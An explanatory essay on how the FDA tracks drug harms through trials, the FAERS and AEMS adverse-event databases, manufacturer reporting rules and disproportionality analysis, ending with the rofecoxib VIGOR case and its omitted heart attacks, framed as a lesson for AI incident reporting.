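# How the FDA monitors drug safety without relying on manufacturers, and whether AI incident reporting could do the same

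## What a drug's maker knows and what independence from it means

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine and monitors the medicine for as long as it is sold. For approval, the agency relies mostly on evidence from the company that applies, called the sponsor. Some harms appear only later, when far more people take the drug than took it in trials, and by then the sponsor has an interest in defending its product. The FDA therefore has two other sources of information. One is reports of suspected side effects, which it long collected in a database called FAERS and has collected since March 2026 in a successor called AEMS. The other is Sentinel, a system that analyses insurance claims and health records. Governments similarly depend on AI developers to learn how AI systems fail, so how well these two sources have worked can help show what AI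 incident reporting could achieve.

### Who produces the evidence

A company that wants to sell a drug first runs laboratory and animal tests, then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people. It runs the human trials in three phases, each with more participants than the last, and submits the data and its own analysis in an application. According to *Development & Approval Process*, the FDA's public description of the system, the agency's physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review what the company sends but, apart from some limited research, do not test drugs themselves.

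Sponsors vary widely in how much of a trial they run. According to *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (2012), some companies only supply free drugs, while others run the whole trial and publish it without any academic author. The sponsor often owns the data, and the academic authors may have only limited access to it. These arrangements are not secret, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, quotes as a model of good disclosure a statement that Merck had a role in designing a trial it funded, collecting, analyzing and interpreting the data, and writing the report.

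*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 600 trials. Companies helped fund 68% of them and fully funded about half. Company analysts took part in 47% and did all of the analysis in 21%. Of the trials with company money, 89% reached conclusions in favour of the treatment. That figure is hard to interpret because companies drop weak drugs before the large trials, and researchers probably cite successes more than failures. Highly cited trials are also a poor sample of the trials that support approvals. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. The industry-sponsored share of the supporting studies rose over the period, and from 2017 on the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one.

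The FDA sees much more of this evidence than a reader of medical journals does. In its non-binding guidance *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), the FDA asks companies for a detailed file on each trial participant who suffers a liver injury. The file should include when the person started and stopped the drug, which other medicines they took, how much alcohol they drank, their hepatitis test results, and any hospital discharge summary or autopsy report. With records this detailed, FDA reviewers can run their own analyses of the company's data, and they often do. The FDA acknowledges that it and the drug's maker may reach different conclusions from the same data.

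European regulators have had less data to work with. Their assessments rest mainly on company summaries and study reports, in formats that do not allow further analysis, according to *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*. In September 2022, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a pilot in which companies submit patient-level data. In the pilot, 83% of survey respondents saw some added value, including insights that the summaries had not shown, according to EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*. But only five applications had joined by the end of 2023, and the respondents were rating their own project. The pilot was still voluntary in July 2025, according to EMA's *Questions and Answers about the clinical study data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2025), although EU law already lets regulators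 demand such data in individual cases.

An FDA statistician who re-analyses a sponsor's data can catch a poor method or a convenient cut-off date, but even with better access cannot recover what nobody recorded. The sponsor decided whom to enrol, how long to follow them, what to compare the drug with and which questions to ask. For example, many antidepressants affect sexual function. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) warns that routine monitoring tends to underestimate such effects or miss them entirely, so the FDA wants trials to use targeted questionnaires. If a trial didn't use one, re-analysis cannot supply the missing answers.

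An insurer's record of a hospital stay exists because the hospital wanted to get paid, whether or not the drug's maker wanted to know about the stay. Such records have plenty of faults, but the maker's choices about what to measure don't affect them.

### Why trials miss harms

Even a sponsor with perfect intentions would miss rare harms because its trials include too few patients. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it. The chance that any one patient avoids it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n patients in the trials avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The trials would show no cases 5% of the time if (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

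Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who might read too much into a run of operations without a disaster, and credited the formula to Hanley. The FDA applies it to drug trials. If 3,000 well-observed patients show no cases, the agency can be 95% confident only that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. At that rate, there would be a thousand cases among a million users.

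Most drugs withdrawn for liver damage caused death or a transplant in about 1 in 10,000 users or fewer. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a programme of 3,000 patients has roughly a one in four chance of including at least one case. A sponsor would need 30,000 patients to be 95% sure of seeing one.

Real programmes are much smaller than that. For drugs that people take for six months or more for conditions that are not life-threatening, the FDA generally recommends that 1,500 people receive the drug before approval, with 300 to 600 of them taking it for six months and 100 for a year. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) counted the people studied for 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787, or 333 for medicines for rare diseases. These counts are on the high side because they include healthy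 volunteers and people who took only a single dose.

| Patients observed, with no cases of the harm | Highest true rate still compatible with that (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 (the FDA's recommended number for one year of use) | about 1 in 33 |
| 333 (median EU medicine for a rare disease) | about 1 in 110 |
| 1,500 (the FDA's recommended total for long-term drugs) | 1 in 500 |
| 1,787 (median for other EU medicines) | about 1 in 600 |
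| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The number of patients studied before a drug's approval does not seem to be rising. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (2013) cites a median of 1,480 for successful British applications in the late 1980s. Bouwman and colleagues found that the yearly median for all new EU medicines, including those for rare diseases, fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards.

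The top row of the table matters most for harms that take time to develop. If a drug damages an organ only after a year of use, the 1,500 people who took it for less time provide almost no evidence about that damage, and the 100 who took it for a year could all stay well even if the true rate were 3%. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen injured the liver over many months, sometimes fatally, and elderly patients were especially at risk.

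Sponsors also often leave elderly patients out of trials. *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2019) lists them and children as the groups most often missing from trials before approval, unless the drug is meant for them. The FDA adds people who have other diseases or take other medicines, and urges sponsors to enrol more people from all these groups. Sponsors have decent reasons for leaving them out, since it is easier to see whether a drug works in a uniform group. But an 80-year-old with diabetes and five prescriptions then takes a drug that was tested on people quite unlike her.

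The rule of three does not cover a separate problem, which is detecting harms that are already common among patients. Liver failure so rarely happens on its own that one well-documented case with no other explanation stands out, but a heart attack in an older patient doesn't. Suppose 1% of a drug's intended patients have a heart attack each year, and the drug raises this to 1.5%. A one-year trial with 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on placebo would expect about 22 heart attacks against 15, a gap that chance could easily produce. Yet among a million users, the drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year, fifty times the number of cases from a drug that causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 users.

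Trials can still reveal a drug's risk of severe harm, because sponsors can look for the milder damage that comes before it. When a drug injures liver cells badly enough that bilirubin, a waste product, builds up in the blood, about one patient in ten goes on to die or need a transplant. These milder cases are therefore about ten times as common as death or transplant, and much easier to find in a small trial. Trials of dilevalol, a blood-pressure drug, found two such cases in about 1,000 exposures. The FDA, which treats two cases as highly predictive, did not approve the drug, and a study of patients taking it in Portugal found fatal liver injury. The method works only if the harm has a known precursor and investigators test patients' blood often enough to catch it. In a sponsor's trial, the sponsor's protocol sets how often they test.

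### Reading evidence from outside a trial

After approval the evidence comes from ordinary medical care, and four terms are needed to read it.

An adverse event is any harm a person experiences after taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. A woman who breaks her wrist a week after starting a sleeping pill has had an adverse event, whether the pill made her unsteady or she slipped on ice.

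A safety signal is information suggesting that a drug may cause a harm. Someone still has to test whether it does. Dilevalol's two liver cases were an unusually strong signal. *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* (Gavin, Sundermann and Wieland, 2025) describes how staff must validate each signal and rank it against the others before anyone acts on it.

The denominator is the number of people exposed to a drug, or their total time on it. Forty reports of stomach bleeding on a painkiller are alarming if 4,000 people took it and mean very little if 40 million did. The choice between people and time matters because a thousand patients who each took a drug for a month had far less time to be harmed by it than a thousand who took it for a year. The number of reported cases is often just as uncertain. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety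 signals* (2023) suggests repeating the calculation with up to ten times the observed cases, to allow for unreported ones.

Confounding is a misleading difference in outcomes that arises because the groups being compared already differed in risk. For example, doctors often prescribe insulin late in diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already higher, so insulin can appear to cause heart attacks that the disease caused. This example comes from *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024), by Hammad, Davis and Afsar, who work for drug companies. A manufacturer has an interest in blaming confounding when its product looks dangerous, and will sometimes be right.

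The standard remedy for confounding is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. Hammad and colleagues note that small groups can differ by accident and that dropouts can upset the balance between groups. Randomisation is still the best remedy available, and before approval the sponsor usually controls the trial. Health records cover millions of patients whom no sponsor selected, but their doctors chose the drugs for reasons that may themselves predict the outcome, so evidence independent of the manufacturer is not necessarily better.

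### Four questions about independence

"Independent" can mean several things here, and it helps to ask of each warning about a drug:

1. Who notices the harm? It may be an investigator in the sponsor's own trial, or a patient, a doctor, an academic or an FDA analyst.
2. Who gathers the record? Whoever does so decides what it contains and what it leaves out.
3. Who analyses it? The analyst chooses the comparison group, the time window and the method, and different choices can make a risk appear or vanish.
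4. Who pays for the work, or can compel it? A question that only the manufacturer can afford to answer may wait a long time.

The FDA can order a sponsor to carry out a study after approval, which it calls a postmarketing requirement, but this power is weaker than it sounds. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reported from the records that many of the studies that companies owe after approval are behind schedule or overdue. The FDA is also short of the staff it needs to do the analysis in-house. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, described an agency still recovering in November 2026 from a mass departure of staff the year before.

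A channel can be independent on one of these questions and dependent on another. When FDA reviewers re-analyse a sponsor's trial, their analysis is independent, but the data still come from the sponsor. Under a postmarketing requirement, the FDA orders a study, but the sponsor pays for it, gathers the data and usually analyses them first. A doctor may notice a side effect independently but report it to the manufacturer, whose staff then write the account that reaches the FDA. Sentinel, which the FDA built after Congress told it in 2007 to find ways of using outside data, draws on records that insurers and health systems keep for their own purposes. But an FDA analyst may search those records because of a suspected risk that first appeared in the sponsor's own trial.

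## Reports of suspected side effects: FAERS and its 2026 successor

The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) and its successor, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), hold spontaneous reports, which patients, clinicians and companies send in outside any planned study. These reports are crude evidence, but reports on individual patients are the most common source sponsors use to update the safety information on an approved drug's label, according to the FDA's *Sociodemographic Characteristics of Adverse Event Reporting*.

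### Two routes to the FDA

Suppose a man starts a new diabetes drug and his skin turns yellow six weeks later. His doctor takes him off the drug and he recovers. US law does not require either of them to report the jaundice. If one of them does, there are two places to send the report.

The direct route is MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme for the public and for health professionals. A report needs only a patient, a product, an event and someone reporting it. Leah Herity of the FDA's pharmacovigilance division listed these at a public session in June 2026, according to Citizen Portal's *How FDA's Division of Pharmacovigilance tracks drug safety* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the session. The FDA's evaluators usually want far more, including the date the jaundice began, the man's other illnesses and medicines, whether he got better after stopping the drug (a "dechallenge") and whether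 the jaundice came back if he restarted it (a "rechallenge"). If the doctor leaves out the recovery, the FDA may never learn of it. Dal Pan, speaking as director of the FDA's surveillance office, told Managed Healthcare Executive that the agency did not have enough staff to follow up each report routinely.

The other route is through the manufacturer. The doctor might phone the company to ask whether anyone else has reported jaundice, and that call is enough to start a report. Company staff take down the details, replace the man's name with a code, write a short medical narrative, pick standard terms for what happened and send the file to the FDA electronically. They also decide whether the event counts as serious and whether the drug's label already covers it, and those two decisions determine how soon the FDA hears about the jaundice.

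### What the manufacturer must do

Federal regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, require a company to review every adverse event it learns of from any source, foreign or domestic, including unpublished scientific papers. An event is serious if it leads to death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Other important medical events can also count as serious if, based on medical judgement, the patient might need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes.

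An event is "unexpected" if it is not on the drug's current label. A more severe or more specific version of a listed event also counts as unexpected. If the label mentions only hepatitis, for example, a case in which liver tissue dies is unexpected, even if pharmacologists could have predicted it.

| What the company learns of | When it must report to the FDA |
|---|---|
| An event that is serious and unexpected | As soon as possible, and within 15 calendar days of first hearing of it |
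| New information about such an event | Within 15 calendar days of receiving it |
| An event that is serious but on the label, or not serious | Every quarter for three years after approval, then every year |
| A serious and unexpected event in a study after approval | Within 15 days, but only if the company concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused it |

A company must send a spontaneous report even if it is sure that the drug did not cause the event, though the regulation lets it deny any link. For events in a study, shown in the last row of the table, the company first judges whether the drug could have caused the event, and the 15-day duty applies only if it thinks so.

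The company must also investigate each serious and unexpected event and keep a record of any failed attempts to learn more. If the label names another firm as packer or distributor, that firm can send the reports it receives to the company within five days instead of submitting them to the FDA. The company must keep its records, including raw data and letters, for ten years.

If a company doesn't keep these records or make these reports, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval. This penalty is severe and awkward to use, because it would also take the drug away from patients who are doing well on it. Lawmakers have begun to set reporting deadlines for AI developers too, and will have to choose penalties they are willing to use.

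### Most reports come through manufacturers

The FDA's *Reports Received and Reports Entered into FAERS by Year* (2015) shows how many reports came by each route up to early 2015.

| Year | Direct to the FDA | Through manufacturers | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 20,979 | 314,772 | 6.2% |
| 2009 | 34,165 | 456,560 | 7.0% |
| 2012 | 29,026 | 904,489 | 3.1% |
| 2014 | 34,246 | 1,170,439 | 2.8% |

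These are only the reports that the FDA entered into its database. The agency left out some of the less urgent ones that manufacturers sent on paper, so the true share of direct reports was slightly lower. Between 2006 and 2014, the number of reports from manufacturers nearly quadrupled, while the number of direct reports rose by about 60%.

The latest figure, which is rougher, comes from the June 2026 session, where FDA staff said that about 5% of the more than 2 million reports a year came directly through MedWatch, according to Citizen Portal. That would be about 100,000 direct reports a year, which suggests that direct reporting has recovered somewhat since 2014. Manufacturers still send roughly 95% of reports.

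The reporter categories on the FDA's public dashboard don't show whether a report reached the agency through a manufacturer. For *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (2026), Lakhan downloaded the dashboard's totals on the day AEMS opened. Of 32.8 million reports, 48.8% were credited to health professionals and 48% to consumers, which leaves almost none for companies. But in the FDA's *FAERS Reporting by Healthcare Providers and Consumers by Year* (2015), the "reporter" is whoever first reported the event, even if that person told the manufacturer and the manufacturer told the FDA. Lakhan adds that the dashboard counts manufacturers' submissions under health professionals, whereas the FDA's downloadable data files list them separately.

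So this channel is much less independent of manufacturers than it looks. For most reports, the manufacturer hears about the suspected side effect first, chooses what to ask the doctor, and writes the account that the FDA reads. A company that buried a report would be breaking the law, and the doctor might also have reported to MedWatch. The company could much more easily ask few questions or act slowly.

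### Late reports

*Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined whether companies met the 15-day deadline. For each report, it compared the date the company said it first received the information with the date the FDA received the report. The study covered 1,613,079 reports of serious and unexpected events from January 2004 to June 2014.

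Companies sent 9.94% of these reports late, about 160,000 in all. About 40,000 of the late reports concerned patients who had died. About 5% of all reports took 16 to 90 days, 2.19% took 91 to 180 days, and 2.47% took more than 180 days, according to Healio's *Reporting of serious AEs to FDA often delayed by drug companies* (2015).

Companies sent 88% of death reports on time, against about 90% of other reports. MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* reports that this small gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, for other medicines, for who had told the company, and for whether the report came on paper. The gap might exist because companies take longer to verify a death, but the researchers pointed out that the rules give them no extra time for this. Checking a death certificate might take a few weeks,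 but I doubt it explains delays of six months.

The true record is probably worse, because companies supply the date from which the deadline is counted and could misstate it. They can also avoid the deadline by classifying an event as not serious. Neither practice would show up as a late report in the data. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) reports that FDA warning letters have accused companies of both.

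Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the study, wrote in an accompanying note that the FDA had taken no disciplinary action over missed deadlines. She suggested that it consider suspending sales or revoking approvals. Prosecutors have sometimes acted where the FDA did not. Three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four drugs, in part for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions, according to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*. But those cases came after the harm was widely known, and they do little to make manufacturers file ordinary reports within 15 days.

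Ma and colleagues proposed that the FDA encourage doctors and patients to report to it directly, which would be simpler than tougher enforcement and would remove the delay at the company. But the FDA would then have many more reports to follow up itself, and Dal Pan said the agency lacked the staff to follow up the reports it already had.

### Incomplete reports

A report that arrives on time can still be too incomplete to be of much use. QuarterWatch, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Safe Medication Practices, examined about 847,000 reports that the FDA received in the year before March 2014. It set a low standard, counting a report as "reasonably complete" if it gave the patient's age and sex and the date of the event. Among serious reports, 85% of those that patients and health workers sent directly to the FDA met this standard, compared with 49.4% of those from manufacturers,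 according to Pharmafile.

The share of reports that were complete was 77.7% for Ariad and 0.9% for Par, and no company matched the 85% for reports sent directly to the FDA, according to Drug Topics' *Incomplete AERs compromise drug safety monitoring* (2015). All of these companies worked under the same rules, so the wide spread suggests that effort matters. Thomas Moore, who led the project, and his colleagues said they could think of no good reason for the gap between manufacturers and the FDA. They later published a peer-reviewed version, *Completeness of Serious Adverse Drug Event Reports* (Moore, Furberg and colleagues, 2016).

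Companies probably have a partial excuse. Someone who fills in a MedWatch form has already decided to report and has the facts to hand, whereas a company may pick up a passing remark during a call about something else and must by law report it. Moore's team complained that this produced thousands of reports of deaths in which nobody had ever suspected the drug. They wanted companies to also ask, whenever they contacted a patient, whether anyone suspected that the drug had contributed.

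Missing details are common. In the data that Lakhan downloaded in 2026, 38.5% of all reports gave no age and 12.4% gave no sex. These totals go back decades, so they don't show whether recent reports are more complete.

### Harms that nobody reports

Most suspected side effects never reach the manufacturer or the FDA. To estimate how many go unreported, researchers need a second count that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report. For example, they might monitor every patient on a hospital ward for drug reactions, then check how many of those reactions appear in the official database.

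Hazell and Shakir gathered 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates of the share of reactions that go unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

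The number of cases behind each report is too uncertain to use the 94% as a multiplier. A report stands for about 17 cases if 94% go unreported, but for between five and six at 82% and for 50 at 98%. Reporting also varies between similarly alarming reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. In a study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions at a single Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of the cases.

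Reporting also varies systematically by place. FDA researchers counted the reports that consumers sent directly to the agency from each US county between 2011 and 2015. The lowest quarter of counties sent fewer than 5.5 reports per 100,000 residents over the five years, and the highest quarter sent more than 17.6. Reporting tended to be lower in counties with lower incomes, more rural residents and more people with limited English. The number of prescriptions per resident made no difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. A drug that mainly harmed people in poor rural counties could therefore go unnoticed for longer than one that mainly harmed people in rich suburbs.

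### Finding a signal without a denominator

The FDA can't use these reports to calculate how often a drug causes side effects, because it doesn't know how many people took the drug or how many harms went unreported. Humira, an arthritis drug, had 662,612 reports in Lakhan's count, more than any other product. That partly reflects how many people have taken it and for how many years.

Analysts therefore compare the mix of reports instead. If an event makes up a much larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all other drugs, the drug may be causing it. This is disproportionality analysis. Here is an invented example with 100,000 reports:

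| | Reports naming the event | Reports naming other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 98,800 | 99,000 |

The event appears in 30 of 1,000 reports on the drug, or 3%. It appears in 200 of 99,000 reports on other drugs, or about 0.2%. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = (30 / 1,000) ÷ (200 / 99,000) ≈ 14.9

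If the drug had the same mix of reports as the others, about two of its 1,000 reports would mention the event. Thirty do, so someone should look into it. The ratio compares shares of reports, not numbers of patients, so it does not mean that patients on the drug are 15 times as likely to suffer the event.

The method copes surprisingly well with underreporting, as long as the underreporting is even. If people reported only 6% of every kind of event on every drug, all the numbers in the table would shrink by the same factor and the ratio would stay at 14.9. It goes wrong when something changes the reporting of one drug or one event more than the rest. Each change below leaves the drug's real risk exactly as it was:

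| What changes | Calculation | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30/1,000 ÷ 200/99,000 | 14.9 |
| Publicity prompts 30 more reports of the event on the drug | 60/1,030 ÷ 200/99,000 | 28.8 |
| The manufacturer sends 1,000 more reports of minor complaints about the drug | 30/2,000 ÷ 200/99,000 | 7.4 |
| Publicity about another drug prompts 1,000 more reports of the event on that drug | 30/1,000 ÷ 1,200/100,000 | 2.5 |

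The third row shows that a manufacturer can halve the ratio without hiding anything, by diligently reporting trivial complaints. An analyst can guard against this by counting only serious reports, though the manufacturer is usually the first to decide which reports are serious.

Small numbers of reports can also cause false alarms. If a drug had only ten reports and one named the event, its PRR would be about 50 because of a single patient. *Risk assessment of drug-associated miscarriage using XGBoost and SHAP explainability* searched 36,389 reports on 1,014 drugs and ran four common methods side by side, including the PRR. Two of the others, BCPNN and MGPS, pull results based on few reports towards no association. This removes many false alarms, but it doesn't correct for publicity, which creates large numbers of reports.

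A high ratio is only a reason to read the reports. FDA evaluators then consider the timing of the event, what happened when patients stopped or restarted the drug, whether higher doses did more harm, and whether the patient's illness could explain the event. A few detailed reports can be more useful than hundreds with little detail, so the missing ages and dates are a serious problem.

Congress told the FDA in 2007 to screen the database every two weeks and to publish a list of potential signals every quarter. In 2016, Congress dropped the two-week interval but kept the quarterly list. A drug's appearance on the list means the FDA is evaluating a possible risk, not that it has concluded the drug carries that risk, according to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. The evaluation may end with a new warning on the label, restrictions on use, a request for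 more data, or no action.

### How publicity changes reporting

There is good evidence that FDA warnings speed up reporting. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time from a patient's reaction to the FDA's receipt of the report, before and after the FDA issued an advisory about the reaction. The median fell from 327.5 days to 16 for the antibiotic telithromycin, from 173 to 57 for the stop-smoking drug varenicline, and from 238 to 87 for the diabetes drug exenatide.

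The evidence on whether reports become more numerous, as well as faster, is more mixed. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) examined reports after FDA alerts. For some drugs, reports of the event named in the alert rose sharply, mostly when that event was a heart or blood-vessel problem. But the researchers found no clear pattern by type of drug or topic of alert, so analysts can't apply a standard correction for publicity.

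The extra reports may still be genuine. If 94% of reactions normally go unreported, a news story could easily bring in thirty real cases that doctors would otherwise not have reported. The database cannot show whether the drug has become more dangerous, doctors have become more alert, or patients have started to blame the drug for unrelated illness. Finding out requires counting the event among everyone who took the drug. The FDA later did this with insurance claims when reports of bleeding accumulated for the blood thinner dabigatran.

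### AEMS

The FDA launched AEMS on March 11, 2026. The agency had been handling about 6 million reports a year, on products from drugs to pet food, in seven databases that cost about $37 million a year to run. It expects AEMS to save about $120 million over five years, according to its announcement. If that saving is measured against the old databases' five-year cost of about $185 million, AEMS should cost about $13 million a year.

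| Old database | What it covers | The FDA's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS | Drugs, biologics, cosmetics, colour additives | At launch |
| VAERS | Vaccines | At launch |
| AERS (two databases) | Animal drugs and animal foods | At launch |
| MAUDE | Medical devices | By the end of May 2026 |
| HFCS | Human foods and dietary supplements | By the end of May 2026 |
| CTPAE | Vapes and other tobacco products | By the end of May 2026 |

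The FDA runs the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The FDA listed VAERS among the systems that AEMS replaces, but it also described the change only as displaying VAERS data in AEMS.

The progress of the later moves is less clear. On June 4, Chen (2026) wrote in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, a guide for device companies, that AEMS had replaced MAUDE. But in late July, the FDA's own page still said that the agency "is implementing" the consolidation. openFDA, the agency's public data service, updated its counts of device problems on October 20, but the update does not show which database now holds the reports.

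Real-time publication changed less for drugs than the FDA suggested when it presented this as one of the main gains over the earlier quarterly releases. The agency had already begun updating the FAERS dashboard daily in August 2025, as Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out daily updates to adverse event dashboard* reported. The FDA still releases the full data files to researchers quarterly. AEMS does add a single place to search that doesn't require the database skills the old files did.

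Easier access has drawbacks. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* noted that the FDA had not made clear how it would check the credibility of reports it publishes in real time. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized*, a law firm's advice to companies, warned that plaintiffs' lawyers and advocacy groups would run their own comparisons and might misread them. That warning clearly serves the interests of the firm's clients, but the arithmetic above supports it. A misleading chart that spreads widely could also prompt new reports, which would make the next chart look worse.

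Manufacturers' reporting duties did not change under AEMS. The 15-day deadline, the periodic reports and the definitions of "serious" and "unexpected" were still in force in July 2026, in a regulation the FDA last amended in 2014. For devices, the agency changed some codes companies use in electronic reports, but not what they must report. Companies therefore still write most of the reports that AEMS displays.

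The FDA says that AEMS will also accept whistleblower submissions, which could make the system more independent because a company's staff could report problems without going through its safety department. An employee who knew that the company was withholding reports of deaths, for example, could tell the FDA. But even complete and accurate reports would not show how many people had taken the drug without being harmed.

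## Rofecoxib and rosiglitazone: outsiders measure two drugs' heart risks

Heart attacks are so common that spontaneous reports rarely expose a drug that causes them. In May 1999 the FDA approved two drugs that later raised this problem: rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller from Merck, and rosiglitazone (Avandia), a diabetes drug from a company that soon became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). For both drugs, people outside the company tried to measure the risk in groups with a known number of patients.

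### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, while blocking COX-1 makes the stomach lining more vulnerable to ulcers and blood platelets less likely to clump. Merck expected rofecoxib to spare the stomach because it blocks only COX-2. For the same reason, the drug does not stop platelets from forming the clots that cause heart attacks.

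Merck scientists predicted in 1996 that patients would have more heart disease on rofecoxib than on an aspirin-like drug, according to a document that Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, cited at a Senate Finance Committee hearing in November 2004. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, replied that his scientists had expected the older, aspirin-like drugs to protect the heart, not rofecoxib to harm it. Under either explanation, a patient choosing between the two would have a higher risk of heart attack on rofecoxib.

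The trials before approval could not show whether the drug raised heart risk. They included about 5,000 patients, but only 752 had taken one of the two usual doses for a year or more, by Psaty's figures. The FDA's medical reviewer wrote that she could not tell whether the risk was higher and that a larger database would be needed to find out. The FDA approved the drug anyway, after a six-month priority review.

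Merck designed its largest trial, VIGOR, to prove rofecoxib's benefit to the stomach. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports that the investigators randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the usual dose. They left out anyone who took aspirin or had recently had a heart attack. Over a median of nine months, patients had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 4.5 on naproxen.

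Heart attacks were more common on rofecoxib, affecting 0.4% of patients compared with 0.1% on naproxen. The paper described this as a lower rate on naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2, which is equivalent to a rate five times as high on rofecoxib. Psaty calculated that treating 1,000 such patients for a year with rofecoxib rather than naproxen would prevent 24 stomach and gut events, about eight of them serious, and add six heart attacks. About a quarter of heart attacks are fatal, whereas most patients recover fully from the stomach events.

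VIGOR had no placebo group because patients with rheumatoid arthritis could not reasonably go without pain relief for months, so the trial alone could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck concluded that naproxen prevented them. Gilmartin told the senators that naproxen, taken twice a day, affects platelets much as aspirin does, and that two Merck trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems had found no difference between rofecoxib and placebo.

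The main problem with this explanation is the size of the gap. If rofecoxib were harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to produce the fivefold difference. Aspirin prevents perhaps 20% to 35%, according to Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford researcher who also testified. Even if naproxen prevented 25%, rofecoxib would still have had to multiply the risk by 3.75. Merck had some room for doubt, because VIGOR recorded few heart attacks and the true ratio could have been as low as 1.7. But if rofecoxib were harmless and naproxen prevented 35% of heart attacks, the ratio would be only about 1.5.

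### Three missing heart attacks

The published paper left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. The journal's editors gave the figures in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005).

| Patients | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as published | 17 in 2,315 person-years | 4 in 2,316 person-years | 4.25 |
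| All, with the three added | 20 in 2,698 | 4 in 2,699 | 5.00 |
| Those with no medical need for aspirin, as published | 9 in 2,220 | 4 in 2,224 | 2.25 |
| The same group, with the three added | 12 in 2,593 | 4 in 2,597 | 3.00 |

Merck argued in its defence that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date fixed in advance, according to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal. The editors answered that at least two of the paper's authors knew about the attacks four and a half months before publication, in time to add them to a revision. The editors also found that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it.

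The omission barely changed the heart attack rate on rofecoxib, which was about 7.4 per 1,000 person-years either way. It mattered more for the 96% of patients who had no medical need for aspirin, because all three missing heart attacks were in this group. The paper reported that the difference in this group was not significant, which suggested that the danger was confined to the 4% of patients who should have been on aspirin.

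The FDA had the full count well before most doctors did. According to a timeline in CMAJ, Merck sent it the three extra cases in August 2000, and the agency posted a review listing all 20 in February 2001. Outsiders could then use the FDA's data. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis that drew on unpublished VIGOR data in FDA reports and found significantly more serious clotting events on rofecoxib. Editors at the journal that published VIGOR also saw the three cases in 2001, but until late 2005 they believed the researchers had learned of them too late to include them. A memo that lawyers obtained by subpoena showed that the researchers had known in time.

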